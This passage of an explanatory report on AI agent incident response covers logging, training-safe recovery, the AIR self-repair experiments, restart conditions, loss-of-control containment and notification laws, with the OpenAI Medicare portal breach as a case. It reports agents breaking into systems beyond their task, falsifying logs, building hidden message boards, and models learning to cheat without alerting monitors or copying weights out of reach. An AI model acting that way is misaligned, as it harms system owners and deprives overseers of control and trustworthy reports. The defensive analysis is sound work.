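| Tools | Look up orders, pay refunds, edit customer records | Called the editing tool five times |
| Other agents | Billing agent, for invoices | Sent the billing agent three requests |

Readers of an incident report need to know which tools the agent used, so they can tell which one caused the harm, and which other tools it had, so they can see what else was at risk.

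Pustozerova and colleagues also want reports to cover everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the source of any outside data, and the messages between agents. For each tool call, the report should give the identity the agent used and the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the work. They say the records of memory, delegation and communication go beyond the earlier framework by Ezell and colleagues, which concentrated on incidents without an attacker. An attacker might plant a false note in the agent's memory weeks before the agent acts on it, and a log of only the day of the incident would not show where the note came from.

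Some records have to be interpreted before investigators can use them. For example, a log from an agent that operates a web browser may record only where on the screen it clicked, when investigators need to know that it clicked "approve".

The list is preliminary and based on expert opinion. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be compulsory and how long before and after an incident the log should run. They wrote the list for attacks but suggest that the description of the agent may also suit incidents that the agent caused.

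### How much to log, and for how long

The reason to log everything is that nobody can recreate most of this evidence afterwards. Storage is rarely an obstacle for a small operator. If each of the refund agent's 670 daily conversations produces 300 kilobytes of text, a year's records take up about 73 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

Privacy is a bigger problem because the logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which may mention injuries. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold to what they need. Anyone who breaks into a complete log gets all of it. Logged authentication tokens are especially dangerous if they still work. The retailer can log an identifier for each token instead of the secret itself.

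Keeping logs for only a short time is also risky, because people often discover agent incidents late. TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach. An organisation that keeps logs for 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones before such a warning arrived. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the EU AI Act's six-month minimum may be too short if an attacker plants a compromise gradually.

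Saul advises operators to keep logs for at least their mean time to detect an incident. The mean is a weak guide, however, because a few incidents detected very late can account for much of it. If a firm detected ten incidents after 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 20, 30, 72, 84 and 420 days, the mean would be about 65 days, and logs kept for only that long would have expired before the firm detected three of the ten.

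The retailer could keep the full text for 90 days, encrypted, and require two people to open it. After that, it could keep only tool calls, versions, permissions and approvals for two years, with codes in place of customers' names. Opening an incident would suspend deletion of the affected records. If a problem were discovered after 90 days, the full text would already be gone, so an agent that handles more dangerous work may need a longer period. National Law Review advises companies to decide before an incident how to resolve conflicts between preserving evidence and deleting personal data.

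The retailer also doesn't have to disclose everything it logs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker could provoke an incident just to make a company publish confidential details in its report.

### The agencies' practices on evidence and shutdown

Under the October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, laboratories should keep more than logs. According to National Law Review, they should also keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), checkpoints saved partway through training, the test environment, and rejected actions and tool calls, as far as an investigation needs them. With the weights and environment, researchers can rerun the model from just before it went wrong. METR did not have that option after the attack on Hugging Face. A retailer that rents its model can't save the weights, so it has to ask the supplier to keep that version available.

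The agencies recommend that, when shutting down an agent, laboratories stop the affected runs, revoke any credentials it accessed, rebuild compromised environments and remove ways for it to return, such as backdoors in code and hidden communication channels. They also recommend checking whether similar agents took part or got past the same control.

The agencies want people to verify the key facts and models from outside the original family to cross-check them. METR's analysis agents ran on one of the models under investigation. A model from another developer might have been more sceptical of the July transcripts, although nobody has tested this. Using one means either sending confidential transcripts to a competitor or running an open model in-house. Either way, the transcripts may contain exploits aimed at the model reading them, a risk the agencies warn about for monitored outputs.

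"Training-safe recovery" applies to incidents during training. Training rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour, so a careless repair can teach the model to hide what it did. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and a monitor catches the 80 in which the model's reasoning mentions cheating. If the laboratory penalises those 80 and rewards the other 20 as successes, the model learns to cheat without mentioning it. The monitor then catches fewer cases, even if the model cheats as often as before.

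The agencies want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the conduct nor make it harder to detect. For example, the laboratory could discard all 1,000 attempts, return to a checkpoint from before the cheating began and remove the flaw that made cheating possible, but this would throw away good work. It could also keep one monitor out of training and use it only to check the result. This helps only if the laboratory never uses that monitor's findings to decide what to reward.

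The evidence for these practices is mostly professional experience. ExecutiveGov reports that they draw on NIST's general incident guidance and its AI centre's tests of advanced models.

### Automated response in the AIR experiments

MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may happen faster than people can react. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested software that lets an agent respond to its own incidents. A developer writes rules in ordinary English, each naming the tool that triggers a check, the condition that counts as an incident, and the steps to repair it. For example, one rule triggers a check whenever the agent runs code. If a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected folder, the agent must delete the copy and look for other copies.

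After each matching tool call, the agent checks the condition. If there is an incident, it uses its own tools to carry out the repair steps and ends the task. It then generates a new rule to block similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tried this on three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5: code agents, embodied agents that handle objects in a simulated home, and computer-use agents that operate a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks and counted only those that led to an incident. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the repair worked. Adding up the published categories gives these totals:

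| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Effective new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 judged repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Embodied | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Computer-use | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The perfect repair rate for code agents covers only about a fifth of their incidents, because Xiao and colleagues treated the other 445 as irreversible, including deleted files and sensitive data posted online. They also don't explain why one category has 25 effective new rules but only 19 detected incidents, when the software is supposed to generate a rule only after detecting an incident.

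The researchers found no existing system to use as a baseline, so they compared AIR with a version that had no written repair steps. Without the steps, the repair rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0% for embodied agents and from 97.7% to 76.6% for computer-use agents, and repairs took about 30% longer. The gap for computer-use agents is probably overstated, because the two rates seem to use different totals. The 97.7% matches 43 repairs out of 44 detected incidents, while the 76.6% matches 36 out of all 47 incidents. With 47 as the total for both, the rates would be 91% and 77%, which still favours written steps.

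In another experiment, the agents attempted the same sample of tasks three times, and the software kept the new rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for code agents, from 67 to 5 to 2 for embodied agents, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for computer-use agents. Because the tasks were the same each time, the results show that the rules stop repeat incidents, but they are much weaker evidence that the rules would stop new kinds.

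The software responded quickly by human standards, taking on average 7 to 12 seconds for a check, 11 to 26 seconds for a repair and 36 to 94 seconds for a new rule. But it made harmless tasks take about 1.4 times as long. It raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, although the computer-use agent completed only 8 of its 35. Xiao and colleagues report no such test for code agents. Zero false alarms in 85 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, the refund agent could trigger 23 false alarms a day.

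The success rates probably won't carry over to live systems. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, but an operator can't write a rule for a fault it hasn't thought of. When GPT-5 generated the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for code agents and 89% for computer-use agents, and some rules specified impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

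The checks also come after the action. The refund would have been paid by the time a check had finished, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. Because the agent judges and repairs its own conduct, the checks may work for honest mistakes, but not for an agent that falsifies its logs, as some of OpenAI's did in July.

The finding most likely to carry over is that written repair steps work better than improvised ones. The retailer could automate repairs for mistakes it can easily reverse, such as a misplaced file, and have a separate program check them. It needs a check before any payment or deletion.

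### Conditions for a restart

The agencies advise laboratories to verify containment before any agent resumes work. Adapted for the refund agent, their recovery practices give seven conditions:

1. The unauthorised activity has stopped everywhere, including in queues, scheduled jobs and other agents.
2. The team has saved the evidence.
3. Engineers have rebuilt the agent from versions of its code, instructions and tool settings that they have verified.
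4. They have replaced every key the agent could reach, and repaired or reported any weakness it used.
5. The monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and stop control have all passed a test.
6. The new controls block a replay of the incident.
7. A named person has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

The replay in the sixth condition tests the controls, so its result doesn't depend on what the model would do next time. Engineers send the five recorded changes of bank details to a test copy of the customer database, which should reject all five. They should also send 100 ordinary refunds through a test copy of the payment system to check that the new controls don't block legitimate work.

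A replay can't show what the agent would have tried after the first refusal. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, agents had a new message board within a day. Engineers should therefore also let the rebuilt agent work in a test environment to see whether it looks for another route.

The retailer may never learn why the refund agent changed the bank details, but it can still restart the agent safely if the new controls prevent the harm whatever the cause. The agent never needed to edit bank details, so the retailer can remove that permission permanently. If unexplained conduct involves a permission the agent needs, such as paying refunds, staff should keep approving the agent's actions until the team understands more.

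The agencies say training, testing or deployment should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. At the retailer, the agent's owner can accept a small remaining risk once security agrees, but a senior manager should decide whether to accept a serious one. The engineer who made the repair should not make either decision, because she would be judging her own work.

A useful risk statement is specific, as in this example: "We do not know why the agent changed the details. The database now rejects such changes. The agent can still pay wrong refunds, so we have limited its payments to $1,000 an hour, and staff will check them every hour. This approval ends in 30 days." If the agent pays wrong refunds again, the loss should be no more than about $1,000 before someone notices.

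### What containment cannot do

The agent had paid a $250 refund into one of the changed bank accounts, and by Monday whoever controls that account may have withdrawn the money. Stopping the agent didn't recover the money, though the retailer can ask the bank to do so. Containment also can't undo the disclosure of 200 order histories to a stranger, or restore the only copy of a deleted file. In such cases, it only limits further harm, and the team should move on to compensation, repair and warnings.

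In extreme cases, people might be unable to stop the system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, which covers failures of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not meet the narrower definition, since ordinary measures ended it.

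For cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly, Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from adversarial systems. In an accident, several AI systems might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that stock exchanges use to halt trading in a crash, suit this case. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the systems. An adversarial system works against the responders, so they escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

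Gruetzemacher's containment measures come in three classes:

| Class | What responders shut down or restrict |
|---|---|
| 0 | Particular systems, up to a single data centre |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, autonomous robots |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale, such as power |

Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases where people are about to lose control of their future. A government would need to verify the threat with very high confidence before using them, but his framework largely leaves out detection and verification. Without quick verification, a government might shut down the power because of a false alarm, or wait too long.

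Even successful containment may be temporary. An adversarial system could leave dormant copies on consumer devices and start again when people restore the network. The refund agent's old notes pose the same problem on a much smaller scale. Because of this risk, Gruetzemacher treats "threat neutralization" as a separate step that must come before anyone lifts the restrictions, and he wants systems to restart in a safe mode for diagnosis. His scenarios are hypothetical, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

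He argues that if regaining control is impossible, no response plan can help, and the only useful work is to make that situation less likely beforehand. The agencies include some of this work in their practices, telling laboratories to pay particular attention to the copying of a model's weights and to models running where nobody is monitoring them. If an agent copies its weights to machines its operator can't reach, revoking its keys and cutting the laboratory's network will not stop the copy.

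## Who must be told, and when

When an agent breaks into someone else's system, its operator can stop the agent, but only the system's owner can repair the system, and the owner first has to learn that something is wrong. For Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the warning came 84 days after the break-in.

### The Medicare portal breach

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another government body and then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

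| Australian time | What happened | What OpenAI could know | What Services Australia could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | Its records showed what the agent did, but nobody had spotted it | Its server had received the agent's requests, but nobody had recognised a break-in |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | Which portal the agent had entered | Nothing new |
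| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI sends an email | How the agent got in and which kinds of file it read | The same, if anyone had opened the email |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check | No change | An outsider was reporting a flaw and a break-in |
| 15 September | Testers confirm the flaw, and the portal goes offline at 6 p.m. | No change | The report was right about the flaw |

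The 84 days run from 18 June, the US date of the break-in, to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to send the email. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but OpenAI chose the second. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted more facts before it spoke to those affected, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the email.

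The flaw therefore stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI documented it. Services Australia accounts for the last five or six of those days. OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability" in an email to an address for public tips. The agency's staff began by checking whether the flaw was real. They might have responded faster if OpenAI had opened the email by saying that an AI agent had already used the flaw.

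The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Kwon said staff had treated it as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, a date inferred from Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

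### Why one event can start several clocks

Notification laws protect different things. Privacy law protects the people whose data leaks, AI laws mostly address serious physical or social harm, and infrastructure rules help governments keep essential services running. One event can threaten all three. SC Media's *One report, many missions* says a major cyber incident in the US can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definitions and timelines.

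Reporting deadlines may also run from different events. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives two US examples. Cleared defence contractors must report a cyber incident to the Department of War within 72 hours of discovering it, while listed companies must inform the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. If a company subject to both rules discovers a break-in at 5 p.m. on a Friday and decides on Monday that it matters to investors, its report to the Department is due by 5 p.m. the same Monday and its report to the Commission by the Friday after. The company should therefore record when it learned of the event and when it reached each legal conclusion.

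| Law | Who has the duty | Trigger | Whom to tell, and by when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The market surveillance authority where it happened, within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure) | Delayed in practice, with the high-risk rules, to December 2027 or August 2028 |
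| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | A security failure that leads to loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access | The data protection authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely; the people themselves, without undue delay, if the risk is high | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
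| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of comparable models | A similar list of incidents | A state office, within 72 hours | Enacted, starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | US critical-infrastructure companies, with the exact scope unsettled | A significant cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA, within 72 hours of when the company reasonably believes the incident has occurred, or within 24 hours of making the payment | Passed in 2022, but not binding until a final rule takes effect |

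Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, so it has little effect until the rules defining those systems apply. From then on, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay under Article 55.

SB 53 requires reports of only four kinds of incident. The first two are theft or alteration of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater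 catastrophic risk. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face attack come closest to the fourth kind, though someone would still have to show the greater catastrophic risk.

The US rule that would require infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents is late. Mondaq's *CISA Announces New CIRCIA Town Halls Focused On "Scope And Burden"* gave May 2026 as the expected date, but in September lawyers were still describing the rule as nearly complete. In November, CISA was still asking operators to report voluntarily, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). Federal civilian agencies must already notify CISA of incidents, as set out in CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*.

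On the public facts, the Medicare breach would probably not have required notice under any of the five laws, even if all had applied in Australia. It exposed no personal data, and nobody has reported an injury or a disrupted service. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovering any unauthorised access would have required OpenAI to send its email by 15 August, 26 days before it arrived. Australia is considering mandatory reporting for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

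### Incidents that these laws do not cover

If an incident exposes no personal data and causes none of the harms in the table, all five categories of agent incident can fall outside these laws. The retailer might still have to tell somebody:

| Category | Example at the retailer | Duty under the five laws | Who may still need to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised behaviour | 40 wrong refunds | None | The insurer, if the retailer wants to claim the loss |
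| Overly permissive access | An administrator token that nobody used | None | A business customer whose contract covers near-misses |
| Malicious output | A false claim that a laboratory tested a coffee machine | None | Everyone who received the claim |
| Vendor misbehaviour | The platform replaces the model without notice | None | Business customers, if the retailer promised to tell them of such changes |
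| Oversight failure | Someone switches off approval for large refunds | None | An insurer or auditor who relied on that approval step |

Other laws may apply to the same facts. For example, a coffee machine that gives people electric shocks may have to be reported under product-safety law, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

Many insurance policies require prompt notice of anything that might lead to a claim, and an insurer may refuse to pay if it is told late. The retailer may also have stated on its insurance application that a person approves every refund above $300. If that stopped being true over a weekend, the retailer should tell its broker before there is a claim. National Law Review expects the US agencies' definitions of control incidents and near-misses to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A company that has signed such a contract could then have to report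 an event that no statute covers.

### What NIST, NSA and CISA recommend

The agencies' October practices are voluntary and meant mainly for laboratories, but they go further than the statutes. They cover notice to affected parties, government and the public.

A laboratory should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. By this standard, Anthropic would need to warn the owners of all 15 systems that ran its model's malicious package. The laboratory should also share its timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' incident responders, and pass on lessons to model developers, testing firms and infrastructure providers.

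When reporting to government, the laboratory should first meet its legal duties, including any owed to CISA and law enforcement. It can then voluntarily send details of the control incident to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these reports to explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which system it entered. CISA's own form is less suited to this because it covers malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats, which are an awkward fit for an agent that overstepped its task with valid credentials. But the form takes an estimated 30 minutes to complete, so an operator loses little by filing both kinds of report.

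NIST, NSA and CISA also ask laboratories to report near-misses, which *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) says may reveal gaps in controls. If a payment system blocks an agent's $5,000 refund, there is no victim to warn, but another operator with a weaker payment system would benefit from hearing about it. Laboratories have a reason not to report near-misses, because even a harmless one can embarrass them. The document says some practices may depend on an incident's severity but leaves severity scores for future work, so each laboratory has to decide which near-misses are worth reporting.

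Public disclosure should come as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA. That wording gives a laboratory a lot of discretion over whether and when to disclose. OpenAI did not acknowledge that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards until September, after a press report about a German site, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

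### Warning early or waiting for the facts

First accounts are often wrong. On 18 September, a briefing for the Australian minister said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, credentials or data, although OpenAI's email eight days earlier had described it reading program files. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. This is a good reason to allow incomplete reports, as the GDPR and Article 73 both do, but a weaker reason to send nothing, because the owner of a compromised system can fix the vulnerability without knowing why the agent exploited it.

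Lawyers also worry about how others will use an early statement. The Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026) warns that US congressional committees may compare what a company told regulators and customers with its later testimony, and that Congress generally does not accept common-law privilege as a limit on its requests. Privilege keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A notice that only states facts, such as "our agent entered your server at 4 a.m. and read these files", therefore gives up little protection. National Law Review suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. The operator can keep the analysis from such an investigation separate from a short, dated list of facts and use the same list for every notice.

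Security is the best reason for delay, but it mainly justifies delaying publication. Details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, so the first message to a shared inbox should contain only the name of the affected system, the fact that a break-in has occurred and a request for a secure contact. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The agency was still repairing the code, but the portal had been offline for three days, so publication was less risky than it would have been a week earlier.

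The operator should therefore warn the affected party as soon as it has evidence that its agent reached that party's system, and publish later. Kwon similarly said it is better to inform people "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. After a later incident, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours, so quick notice is possible. But a mistaken warning could occupy the recipient's staff for days. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and at that scale even a few mistakes would waste a lot of people's time.

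The recipient can also lose evidence if it is told late. TechRadar describes 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. On that schedule, the portal's logs from 19 June would have expired on 17 September, and Services Australia was still checking its logs the next day.

### When someone else's agent does the damage

An outsider may know that something broke in without knowing that it was an AI agent, or whose. Suppose the retailer finds that an unknown visitor has used a flaw in its website to copy its supplier price list. It can try to identify the operator in four steps:

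1. Save the full logs, including times, network addresses, accounts, keys and any text or files the visitor left.
2. Look up who owns the network address. This will often be a cloud company, so the retailer writes to its abuse contact and asks it to keep its records and forward a message to the customer.
3. Search for traces that point to a particular operator, such as account names, software packages or storage addresses. Hugging Face had seen the address of OpenAI's package store before it knew whose agents had attacked it.
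4. Report the intrusion to the police and the national cyber agency. They may be able to obtain customer records that a cloud company would refuse to give a stranger.

Reporting also helps because other victims may have evidence that the reporting organisation lacks. For example, one victim may have only a network address, while another has a note in which the agent named its task. CISA revised its reporting form so that analysts can more easily connect attacks on different organisations.

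Once the retailer knows the operator, it should ask for:

- the start and end times of the access, with time zones;
- every file, account and key the agent read, changed or created;
- the part of the transcript that concerns the retailer's systems;
- the flaw the agent used, and whether other agents know about it;
- the location of any copied data, and written confirmation once the operator has deleted it;
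- a named person who can answer questions at any hour.

The operator may refuse some of this, and an outsider usually has no contract to rely on. If the operator is a laboratory, the retailer can point to the agencies' advice to share timelines and transcripts. The retailer should secure its own systems without waiting for a reply. TechRadar notes that the agencies tell laboratories to revoke only credentials that the laboratories control, so the retailer has to replace its own keys and search for anything the agent left behind.

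All this is easier if the operator makes contact first, but the operator needs an address to write to. In 2026, a researcher found CISA's internal cloud keys in a public code repository. *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that nine of his emails went unanswered, and that CISA heard about the keys only when a journalist called. CISA admitted that its reporting channels were poorly defined. Six days after CISA published its account of the incident, it and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to publish contact details in a security.txt file (a standard text file on a website), keep vulnerability reports separate from customer support, and acknowledge them, ideally within two or three business days.

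That deadline is fine for a flaw nobody has used, but too slow for a break-in. Services Australia opened OpenAI's email in about 36 hours, within the recommended time. The retailer could add one question to its reporting page, "Has someone already entered our systems or received our data?", and send any message with a yes to the security engineer on call. Staff who handle these messages should also be polite to strangers. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises against reflexive legal threats because they can deter people from reporting in good faith.

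### One customer list sent to the wrong company

At 4 p.m. on Friday 4 December, a delivery agent at the retailer emails a customer list to a kitchen wholesaler instead of a courier with a similar name. The list contains the addresses and complaint notes of 1,200 customers in the EU. Six notes describe injuries, and 40 entries are for employees of a hotel chain that buys from the retailer. At 5:30 p.m. someone at the wholesaler phones to ask what the file is.

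The retailer pauses the agent and confirms from its sent mail that the list went out. To be cautious, it treats 5:30 p.m. as the moment it became aware.

| Whom to tell | Why | When |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler | It can stop the data from spreading | At once, in the same phone call |
| The agent's platform | It may hold records that will otherwise expire | Friday evening |
| The hotel chain | Its contract requires notice within 24 hours | By 5:30 p.m. on Saturday |
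| The six customers whose notes describe injuries | Health details make a high risk more likely | Saturday |
| The data protection authority | Article 33 of the GDPR | By 5:30 p.m. on Monday |
| The insurer | The policy requires prompt notice | Monday |
| The other 1,194 customers | The law may not require it, but they may receive scam calls that mention their orders | Tuesday |

A contract sets the earliest fixed deadline, and an engineer who knows only the GDPR's 72-hour deadline would miss it. The retailer asks the wholesaler to delete the file, say who opened it and confirm both in writing. The retailer can ask for immediate deletion because it has its own copy of what the agent sent.

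If a trustworthy recipient deletes the file quickly, the risk may be low enough that the retailer doesn't have to report the breach to the authority, but it would still have to record the breach and its reasons for not reporting. Here, the retailer reports because it doesn't know the wholesaler and the file contains health details. If the retailer has no office in the EU, it may have to notify the authority in every member state where affected customers live.

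The other four laws don't apply because the agent is not a high-risk system, the retailer doesn't develop frontier models, and the US infrastructure rule isn't final. If the investigation finds that an attacker planted the wholesaler's address, the GDPR duties stay the same, but the retailer should also contact the police.

In its report on Monday, the retailer writes, "The wholesaler tells us that one employee opened the file and has deleted it." On Wednesday, the wholesaler phones again to say that its own sales agent read the email on Friday, copied all 1,200 people into its marketing list and sent advertisements to 300 of them. The retailer updates its report the same day, which is simple because the report attributed the earlier statement to the wholesaler. It also writes to the customers again, starting with the 300 who were sent advertisements. The wholesaler now has an agent incident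 too, and may have its own 72-hour deadline.
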